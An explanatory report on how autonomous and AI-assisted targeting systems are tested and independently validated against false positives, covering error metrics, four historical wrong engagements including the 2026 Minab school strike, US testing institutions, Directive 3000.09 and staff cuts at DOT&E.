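# Red-team exercises and independent validation of autonomous targeting systems against false positives

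## What is an autonomous targeting system, and what counts as a false positive?

An autonomous targeting system is a combination of sensors and software that finds possible military targets, identifies them and in some cases attacks them, with little or no human input. The term covers drones that circle over an area and dive on what they find, missiles that home in on a target after launch, and headquarters software that proposes targets to staff officers. A false positive is something the system wrongly marks as a valid target, such as a tractor marked as a tank or an allied truck marked as an enemy one. Unless someone rejects it in time, a false positive can lead to an attack on civilians or friendly troops.

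Armed forces test for these errors before they put a system into use. The maker runs many of the tests, but separate organisations run others because the maker has an interest in a good result. Some tests are red-team exercises, in which a group plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail. Governments classify most of the results, so much more is public about how such tests should be run than about their results.

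States have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Much of the public debate uses the Pentagon's terms from Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The definitions below follow the directive's January 2023 text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, so later wording may differ.

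### From sensor to strike

The kill chain is the military term for the path from the first sight of a target to its destruction. Armies divide it differently, but six steps cover it: detect, classify, identify, track, decide, and engage.

When a drone with an infrared camera flies over a country road, detection separates an object from the background, such as a warm patch on a cold field. Classification gives the object a type, such as a tracked vehicle or, with a closer view, a tank. Identification determines whose tank it is, and sometimes which individual tank. Tracking follows the same object as it moves or passes behind trees, so that the tank an officer approves is still the one under the crosshairs two minutes later. The decision is whether to attack, which depends on orders, the law of war, who is nearby and whether the strike is worth it. Engagement is firing the weapon and guiding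 it to the target.

These steps don't always happen in this order. Tracking often starts before classification, because a few seconds of movement help to tell a truck from a shed. But an error in one step carries into the steps after it. If the classifier labels a tractor as a tank, whoever decides whether to attack will do so on the basis that it is a tank.

### Who does which step

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target, which is part of the decision in the scheme above. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or target groups that an operator has selected. A decision-support system does not fire, but proposes or ranks targets for people who then decide. The directive does not define decision support, because it applies only to weapons.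 However, in a letter to the Secretary of Defense about the coming update, US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) listed such software's recommendations, along with both kinds of weapon, as possible causes of friendly fire.

| Step | Autonomous weapon system | Semi-autonomous weapon system | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software | Software or operator | Software |
| Classify | Software | Software or operator | Software |
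| Identify | Software | Software or operator | Software, analysts or both |
| Track | Software | Software or operator | Software, analysts or both |
| Decide | Software, within limits people set beforehand | Operator | People, from what the software proposes |
| Engage | Weapon | Weapon, which may steer itself | A separate weapon |

The Israeli Harpy, a drone in service since the early 1990s that detects and destroys radar transmitters, is an example of the first column. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) counts it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A newer example is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that can reportedly use AI to select and attack targets without an operator. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic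 Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this requires someone to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without a human in the loop. A weapon that an operator monitors and can stop still counts as autonomous under the directive if it can select and engage targets without further input.

The fire-and-forget missile is the standard semi-autonomous weapon. A person picks the target, and the missile finds its own way there. Some of these missiles lock on only after launch, and the directive counts them as semi-autonomous only if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the selected targets are the only ones in the seeker's view when it switches on. Much of the protection against false positives therefore depends on where and when the crew fires, which a test of the seeker alone would not cover.

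A "target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one, which also leaves unclear what counts as an error. An enemy tank that was never in the formation would be a false positive for a semi-autonomous weapon, but a true positive for an autonomous weapon with orders to attack tanks.

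The best-known American example of decision support is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to use software to identify objects in drone video. Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, is a more recent example, though it fits the category less closely. The Congressional Research Service quotes Anthropic as listing intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's military uses. The list does not include proposing individual targets, and the Pentagon has not published a full account of what Claude does.

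Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous can depend on policy as much as on engineering. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission while an operator supervises. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must approve each attack, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in use. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that another drone, the Turkish Kargu-2, had attacked retreating forces in Libya autonomously. Its manufacturer rejects that reading and says a human operator performs the drone's strikes. The label "semi-autonomous" therefore gives testers little assurance, since the software may be able to choose targets alone as soon as a commander permits it.

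### Counting the errors

Each object a system examines is either a valid target or not, and the system either marks it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Valid target | Not a valid target |
|---|---|---|
| System marks it | True positive | False positive |
| System does not mark it | False negative (a missed target) | True negative |

Three measures follow from the table:

- False-positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives), the share of non-targets that the system marks.
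- Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives), the share of the system's marks that really are targets.
- Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives), the share of real targets that the system marks.

The Department of Defense's manual for testing AI-enabled systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), gives the same formulas for precision and recall. It also lists accuracy, the percentage of all classifications that are correct. Accuracy can be very misleading. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 objects, of which 100 are enemy tanks and 900 are tractors, trucks and sheds. A detector that never marks anything as a tank classifies the 900 other objects correctly, so its accuracy is 90% even though it finds no tanks.

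A working detector usually gives each object a score, say from 0 to 1, for how strongly it resembles a target. The users or makers set a threshold, and the system marks everything that scores above it. With invented but plausible numbers, one detector on that test set might perform like this:

| Threshold | Tanks found | Tanks missed | False positives | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
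| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 9 | 60% | 1% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 45 | 85% | 5% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 97 | 3 | 180 | 97% | 20% | 35% |

Every row shows the same detector at a different threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.2 cuts missed tanks from 40 to 3 but raises false positives from 9 to 180. Reducing both at once requires a better detector, a better sensor or a second source of information. A maker's claim of 97% recall therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Precision also needs careful interpretation, because it drops where real targets are rare, even if the detector is just as good.

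Setting the threshold requires a judgement about the harm each kind of error could do. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile may tolerate false alarms that would be indefensible in a weapon that hunts vehicles in a town. The directive allows for some remaining risk. It calls for reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which it says does not mean avoiding risk by never engaging, but it does not define "acceptable" numerically.

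The false-positive rate is also hard to define because it depends on the number of non-targets. Labelled objects are easy to count, but an empty field has no fixed number of non-targets. Software might scan the field as ten large windows or as ten thousand small ones, so three false alarms could mean a rate of 30% or 0.03%. Testers often report false alarms per square kilometre or per hour instead, but figures in different units are not comparable.

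### Four errors under one name

People use "false positive" for at least four different mistakes, which arise at different steps of the kill chain.

The simplest kind of false positive is a false alarm on empty ground, in which the software marks a sun-warmed rock or a shadow as a vehicle. This detection failure often only wastes a munition, though there may be people in the area whom the sensor did not detect.

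In the second kind of false positive, the software correctly detects a real object but misclassifies it as military when it is civilian, for example by mistaking a tractor for a tank or a bus for a troop carrier.

The third is a friendly force classed as hostile, which is a failure of identification. The image may not show which side a vehicle belongs to. Russia and Ukraine both field the T-72 tank, so even perfect recognition of a T-72 does not establish whose it is. That requires markings, a transponder signal or a reliable map of where one's own units are.

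The fourth mistake is to attack something the system has recognised correctly but that is no longer a lawful target. The law of war protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A building's status depends on its use at the time, so a barracks can stop being a lawful target when the troops move out and displaced families move in. In these cases, the fault lies in the decision to attack or in the outdated information behind it.

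A test of the classifier alone can expose only the first three kinds of error. The tester runs the model on a set of labelled images and compares its output with the labels. This reveals errors on empty ground, civilian vehicles and friendly vehicles only if the set includes images of each. But when the model marks the former barracks as "barracks", its output matches the label, and the tester records a true positive. The strike is wrong because of a fact outside the image, such as a change of occupant last month or a ceasefire order an hour ago. A tester could add images of visible changes of status, such as raised hands or white flags, but most changes don't show in an image.

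To catch this kind of error, testers have to run the whole system: the sensor, the intelligence feeding it, the people, and the procedure for rechecking a target before the strike. The scenario must also include a target whose status changes partway through. The Department of Defense manual requires an evaluation of the model together with the other components and the human users, and lists tests of the model alone as optional.

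The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. This only partly overlaps with false positives. If an operator rejects a false positive, no engagement follows. A missile that veers from a properly chosen tank into a house is an unintended engagement, but it involves no false positive. The barracks full of families fits the term awkwardly, because the commander did intend to hit that building.

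### Verification, validation, testing and red-teaming

Verification checks that a system meets its written specification. Validation checks that it does the job its users need, in the conditions where they will use it. A detector can pass verification and fail validation if, for example, the specification required 95% recall in desert but the detector will be used in forest. In operational testing, military users operate the system in conditions as close to combat as possible, under an organisation separate from the programme. In red-teaming, a group plays the enemy and looks for ways to make the system fail.

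"Validation" has a second meaning in machine learning, where developers use a validation dataset to tune a model while they build it. Under the manual, this dataset comes from the same population as the training data. A high score on it is not evidence of independent validation. For independent validation, the manual requires an independent test dataset that shares no items with the developers' data and that the testers withhold from the developers. It must also include examples unlike the training data, to show how the model performs when conditions change.

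Testers and red teams choose scenes differently, so their results mean different things. A tester tries to use representative scenes. If a detector marks 20 of 2,000 typical non-targets as targets, its false-positive rate in those conditions is about 1%. A red team looks for the worst scene. It might find that the same detector marks a farm trailer as a target 90% of the time when a tarpaulin is stretched over it. That 90% applies only to trailers covered this way, which are rare in the field. Once an enemy learns about the tarpaulin, however, the 1% estimate no longer holds in the field.

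## Would testing have caught the wrong engagements of the past?

Four cases that recur in arguments about targeting software involve an American cruiser in 1988, Patriot air-defence batteries in 2003, Israel's Lavender system from 2023 and the strike on an Iranian school in 2026. None is a clear example of a modern autonomous weapon choosing the wrong target by itself. Patriot comes closest because it could fire automatically, but it sorted targets by fixed rules and people had chosen its operating mode. In the other three cases, people decided to attack. A better test could have exposed the fault in all four cases, but in at least two of them someone had already noticed a serious weakness and nobody had fixed it.

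### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks everything in the air around a ship and guides missiles to the targets the crew selects. The crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

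Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes showed an aircraft climbing through about 12,000 feet at about 380 knots and transmitting a civilian transponder code. Crew members had reported a faster aircraft that was at about 7,800 feet and descending, and one had reported a code they associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack may have led the crew to misread their screens.

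The wrong transponder code probably came from the way the console read transponders. The operator placed a marker over an area on the display, and the marker did not follow the aircraft. It had probably stayed over Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared, so the console may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Altitude was also hard to follow because the large screens in the command room did not show it. The crew had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell a climb from a dive. The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and his ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time.

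The error therefore arose at identification, as the crew read the console. Aegis would have done well in a test of its radar or tracking software alone. To expose the fault, testers would have needed a full crew in a simulated gunfight, an airliner leaving an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft, and a recording to compare with what the crew called out. The Navy later funded research of this kind through its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme, which put teams through simulated air-defence problems.

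### The Patriot batteries, 2003

American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 a battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Patriot's software classifies radar tracks by features such as speed, height and flight path. It misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. This was the first error in each engagement, but a working system for identifying friendly aircraft could still have prevented the shots. Patriot sends a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, but neither aircraft was recognised as friendly in time.

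The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, examined the shootdowns in its *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005). The task force found that the query-and-reply system had performed very poorly. Training exercises had already shown this, and the task force was puzzled that no one had made a robust fix. It also found that batteries had too little information about what other units could see. Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The procedures and training suited a heavy missile attack, in which a crew has seconds to respond, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft.

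Automatic mode explains the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one. A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the battery crew had about a minute to decide and fired because they believed a missile was coming at them. Their training had covered typical threats but included little on recognising false alarms. In the F/A-18 case, the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery was in automatic-fire mode when a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready, and that the system fired once they were.

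The task force's figures also show how a very rare error can make up a large share of engagements. Patriots shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, or about one per 20,000. But real targets were so scarce that Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so the two friendly aircraft made up 18% of the 11 engagements.

A test that fired only target missiles at Patriot would have missed the problem. Testers would have needed to fly many friendly aircraft past the batteries, some with faulty transponders, while several radars operated close together and some batteries lost contact with headquarters. No live exercise can include 20,000 sorties, so they would also have needed to run recorded or simulated tracks through the software. But ordinary training had already revealed the weakness in identifying friends, and the response failed to correct it.

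### Lavender, from 2023

The journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender as Israeli military software that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It fits the definition of a decision-support system. Abraham's article *"Lavender"* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war that began in October 2023, the system had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The air force bombed many of them in their homes, often at night with their families there.

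The article is also the source of the much-quoted error rate of about 10%. According to the officers, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged the system right about a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then authorised its wide use. The people wrongly marked included police and civil-defence workers whose communication patterns resembled those of militants, as well as militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

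The 10% is the share of marked people who were marked wrongly, so the system's precision was 90%. The false-positive rate is a different measure, the share of non-militants who were marked. If the 10% held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly. Gaza had roughly 2.2 million inhabitants, most of them not militants, so the false-positive rate would be below 0.2%. A system's maker could truthfully report either that rate or the 10%.

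The sample of 400 people was large enough for a rough estimate, since chance would typically move the result by no more than about three percentage points either way. The labels are a bigger worry, because the checkers came from the organisation that wanted to use the system and had no independent record of who was a militant. They also checked for affiliation with Hamas, which does not by itself make someone a lawful target, because Hamas ran Gaza's civil administration as well as an armed wing. The result would also not hold if the threshold changed, and the officers said that the number of people marked rose and fell with the definition of an operative.

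The Israeli army disputes the description, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. One of Abraham's sources described spending about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. The army has not published the sample or its results, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

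If the officers' account is right, the error arose at identification, and the army's own spot check had already found it. An independent tester could have added a set of people known not to be militants, including many police officers and militants' relatives, to see which groups the system marked most often. Abraham's sources said that separate software alerted staff when a marked person went home, and that bombs sometimes hit a house after the person had left. A test of Lavender alone would not have counted the deaths in those strikes, so the test would also have had to cover what happened after a person was marked.

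### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during morning lessons. Counts of the dead differ. The conflict research group Airwars identified 157 of them, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and put the total between 157 and 168 (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, 2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission also reported 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died (Human Rights Watch, *Iran*, 2026).

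The building had once been part of the Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, which was a lawful target. Satellite images described in Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers disappeared, and three public entrances opened. They also show a sports field painted on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used that label to produce the strike coordinates without checking it against current images.

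On the public evidence, the missiles at Minab hit the building that officers had selected, but the record misidentified it, as in the earlier example of a barracks that now houses families. Nobody has shown that a classifier made the error. Just Security places the failure at target development, the stage of American planning at which staff confirm that a proposed target is lawful. In the six-step kill chain, that means nobody challenged the outdated identification before the decision to attack.

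#### The warnings

An analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. But the tool had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Congress's audit agency pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

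Three sources told CNN of more recent warnings, The New Arab reported. They said the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly alerted users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had bypassed the alerts for "expediency". If they are right, the software detected that the data was old but could not make anyone stop and check it.

Several human checks also failed or never happened. American doctrine includes an optional procedure called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used it. Military lawyers also review targets, but Just Security points out that a legal review based on the same outdated label would not have exposed the error. Civilian-harm teams normally help planners confirm that targets are military sites and draw up no-strike lists that include schools. Defense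 Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut those teams by 90%, according to The Public's Radio's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*. Bloomberg later reported that none of their specialists assessed the Minab site before the strike.

#### The dispute over AI

Early accounts blamed people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who thought the compound had probably been on a target list that analysts had compiled over decades. Computer vision can detect small changes between old and new satellite images. But reviewers would normally request such a comparison only for a target that already looked odd, and people working from outdated information had little reason to find this one odd.

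In September Bloomberg reported a larger role for software. Sources who had been involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. The sources also said that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg did not report that Maven had ordered or carried out the attack.

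*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, reports that some staff had expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. Its headline goes further than the findings, which also list old data and staff cuts as causes. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. After the strike, however, the company added functions to Maven that re-review the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people missed.

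The two accounts are compatible. Analysts could have left the wrong label in the database, and Maven could then have turned it into a recommendation that looked freshly checked. The disagreement is over who should have questioned the label. Staff who assumed a recommendation meant the data was sound were relying on a check that Palantir says was not its responsibility.

Claude ran inside Maven, but its role is less clear. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes a narrower role, scanning and summarising documents. Neither links Claude to the choice of the school.

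#### The investigation

Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. A preliminary finding in March was that American forces were responsible. The head of Central Command said on 19 May that the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). But a July letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), cited press reports that investigators had submitted it in April and that senior officials were still reviewing it. In early July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame.

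EconoTimes reported that, as of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date for the findings. A week earlier, Bloomberg's sources had said that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. Until the findings are released, outsiders cannot check how much weight Maven's recommendation carried.

#### What could have exposed the fault

An audit of the target database would have been the simplest test. Auditors could have drawn a random sample of entries, compared each with recent images and public maps, and counted those that were out of date. Even a small share of outdated entries would matter in this campaign, which struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. A hypothetical error rate of 2% would mean about 20 mistaken targets in every 1,000.

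To learn whether staff catch the bad entries, which an audit would not show, testers could copy the database, plant sites in it whose use has changed, and have the usual staff prepare a strike list from it at wartime speed. They would then count the planted sites on the approved list. Testers should also record which alerts the staff dismissed, and run the exercise without Maven to see whether its recommendations make people less careful.

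### Where a test must look

Testing the classifier alone would have helped most with Patriot, somewhat with Lavender, and not at all with Vincennes or Minab. In the last two cases, the correct information existed, on the ship's data tapes and in an analyst's note, but it did not reach the people who decided. A test of the whole system should therefore check what information is lost between steps.

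Tests also need realistic proportions of targets and non-targets. Excellent results from a Patriot test with nine missiles and nine aircraft could still give little idea of how the system would perform with nine missiles and 41,000 flights. The non-targets should include those most easily confused with real targets, such as a police officer whose calling habits resemble a militant's or a school inside the former boundary of a base. The correct answers must come from outside the system, or a target like the Minab school will be counted as a true positive.

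Tests should also include time pressure. The Vincennes crew had minutes, the Patriot crews had less, and staff preparing the Iran strikes used Maven to do in minutes what had taken hours in earlier conflicts. A reviewer who would catch an error with more time may miss it at that pace. Experiments on trust in automation give further reason to measure whether human checks work under these conditions instead of assuming they do.

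Problems also have to be fixed once they are found. The Army knew from exercises that Patriot struggled to recognise friendly aircraft, and an American analyst had seen the changes at Minab seven years before the strike. More tests would not have helped unless someone had the authority to delay the system or take the target off the list. The recent cuts to the Pentagon's test office are relevant for that reason.

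These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often such systems fail. Hindsight also makes the right test look more obvious than it was. To prepare for the Vincennes disaster, a tester in 1987 would have had to think of a seven-minute scenario that combined a late airliner, an airfield shared with fighters, a misplaced marker and a gunfight.

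## Who tests these systems, and how independent are the testers?

The Army's own exercises had shown that Patriot struggled to recognise friendly aircraft, and the Army was still free to leave the fault alone. A tester can be honest and skilled and change nothing. Independence therefore depends on more than who runs the trial, and five questions cover most of it:

- Who employs the tester? People whose careers depend on a programme have a reason to go easy on it.
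- Who holds the test data? A developer who has seen the test images can tune the model to them, deliberately or not.
- How much access does the tester have to the model? Someone with only the finished product can count its errors but may not be able to find their cause.
- Who sees the report? A bad result that stays inside the programme office puts no pressure on anyone.
- Who can stop fielding, which means putting the system into operational use?

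The United States publishes more of its rules than most countries do, so outsiders can answer these questions best for American weapons.

### From the maker to the senior review

The maker tests the system first. It has the training data, the model's internal settings and the engineers who built the system, so it is best placed to find the cause of a false positive, but it also wants the contract. The programme office, the team of officers and civil servants that buys the system for one of the armed services, oversees this developmental testing and runs part of it. The office benefits from finding faults early, when they are cheap to fix, but it also has a schedule and a budget to protect.

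Each service has a separate agency for operational testing, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. These agencies report to their service's leaders rather than to the programme manager. For major programmes, federal law bars the maker's staff from taking part in the tests, except in jobs they would also do in war. The agencies' independence is limited because the service they belong to usually wants the weapon.

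Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 partly to deal with that conflict. The president appoints the director, the Senate confirms the appointment, and the director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The office approves operational test plans for the programmes on its oversight list, watches the tests and writes its own evaluations, but runs few tests itself. A major programme cannot begin operational testing until DOT&E has approved the plan, or move to full production until DOT&E has reported. DOT&E can therefore delay a programme, but the Pentagon may still buy a weapon that DOT&E finds does not work.

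Autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review under Directive 3000.09 before formal development and another before fielding. Each review requires approval from three top officials. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking American officer, take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. DOT&E has a seat on the working group that supports these officials but no vote on the approval. Every member of that group must be a federal employee or on active military duty.

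| | Employer | Test data | Access to the model | Readers of the report | Power over fielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | The company selling the system | Its own | Full | Programme office | None |
| Programme office | The service buying the system | Shared with the maker | Whatever the contract allows | Acquisition officials | Can recommend |
| Service test agency | The same service, outside the programme | Its own, withheld from the maker | Usually the finished system | Service leaders, DOT&E | None, though a bad report may cause delay |
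| DOT&E | The Secretary of Defense | Data from the agencies' tests | Mostly through other people's tests | The Secretary, Congress | Can delay full production of major programmes |
| Senior reviewers | The Pentagon's leadership | None of their own | None of their own | Pentagon officials | Can refuse, unless the Deputy Secretary waives the review |

The people who know the model best also have the strongest interest in a good test result, and the officials who can reject the model depend on evidence others gather.

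Commercial AI makes the access problem worse. A company may supply a model over a network and keep its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Testers can then send the model images and count its errors, but they have fewer ways to search for the inputs that cause them. The company might also change the model after the test. The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum does not give testers a right to inspect a model's weights.

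### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The Department of Defense directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to go through verification and validation, and then realistic developmental and operational testing. This applies however the weapon is bought, and whether or not DOT&E oversees it. Testers must look for emergent behaviour, which nobody designed or expected. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that the service can quickly reprogram it with new data. Later software changes need further tests to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features.

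The most demanding rule is that weapons must "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who learn how a system behaves and change their tactics to defeat it. A test against decoys that stay in the same places would hardly satisfy this. The opposing side would need time to study the system and then another attempt to defeat it. This is work for a red team, such as the one that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is building for military AI. The 2023 text limits the rule to enemies who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", so testers don't have to prepare for every conceivable trick, but someone still has to judge what an enemy would find practicable.

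The 2023 revision also changed what the tests are supposed to achieve. The 2012 directive said that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons behaved as intended, while the newer policy section says that they will provide "sufficient confidence". The new wording is more honest in one respect, because no finite number of trials can guarantee how a weapon will behave. But the directive does not define "sufficient" or give an error rate. It tells the under secretary for research to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but does not state any. The section on testing still sets out its requirements "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, so a programme manager and a critic could each quote the directive in support of a different standard.

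#### What escapes the senior review

The test rules cover far more weapons than the senior review does. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review. So are autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects, not people. The directive covers software only if it is part of a weapon.

These rules would probably not have required a senior review of any system in the four historical cases. The Vincennes crew chose its own targets, which would make Aegis semi-autonomous in that engagement. Patriot's automatic mode looks like the supervised local defence that the directive exempts. Maven is not a weapon. Lavender isn't one either, so it would probably not have been reviewed even if an American force had used it. The review covers weapons that choose targets without human involvement,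 but a person took part in the decision in most of the wrong engagements on public record.

A change to an approved weapon can trigger a new review only if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those officials approved before. If engineers retrain the software every few weeks, each update may change little, but 20 updates could together produce a different classifier. The armed service submits the weapon for review and can ask the working group for advice on whether a review is necessary.

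The Deputy Secretary of Defense may also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who would otherwise conduct it. The directive's separate rules on testing still apply after a waiver. However, the directive sets no expiry date for waivers and does not require the Pentagon to publish them.

Outsiders cannot tell how often any of this happens. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The outlet reasoned that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review for any that did. After the 2023 revision, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon had stayed quiet through months of questions about how it was carrying out the new process. Congress has since ordered periodic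 reports on approvals and deployments, but those go to its committees. The lack of refusals in the public record could mean that every weapon was sound or that nobody submitted one.

### What the 2024 manual adds and leaves out

The directive requires rigorous testing but does not explain how to test a model that learned from data. DOT&E filled part of that gap in December 2024 with Department of Defense Manual 5000.101. According to the manual, the decision rules of such a system come from patterns in the training data and are not written by hand. Training the same model twice on the same data can produce two different models, so a test result applies only to the trained version that was tested.

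The manual is stricter than the directive about who holds the data, because of its rule on independent test datasets. It is also more detailed about testing the complete system. For example, engineers often shrink a model to fit the small computer aboard a drone, and under the manual, testers must consider how that affects performance. They must also measure how often the system performs unintended tasks and evaluate the consequences of its errors, which distinguishes a false positive that wastes a minute of an analyst's time from one that launches a missile.

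The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, such as thousands of images marked "tank" or "not tank". This suits a target detector. The manual explicitly excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. DOT&E promised to extend the manual when test methods for these systems mature.

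That leaves a large gap, because Claude, which the American military ran inside Maven during the Iran strikes, is generative AI. A tester who follows the manual would have rules for Maven's image detectors but none for a language model that summarises the intelligence on the same target. The directive's general testing requirement does not cover a language model at headquarters either, because such a model is not a weapon. The June 2026 memorandum could help. It gave the Secretary of Defense, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI, but it calls for publication only "where appropriate".

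### The cuts at DOT&E

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate any function that the law did not require or that duplicated other work, and to cut its civilian staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described the consequences in its June 2026 report *Weapon Systems Testing*.

| Authorised civilian posts at DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
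|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office lost two thirds of its posts within a month and had regained a quarter of those by January. Land warfare, which covers ground vehicles and many of the systems that might target them, recovered the least of any warfare area, with its posts down from 19 to five.

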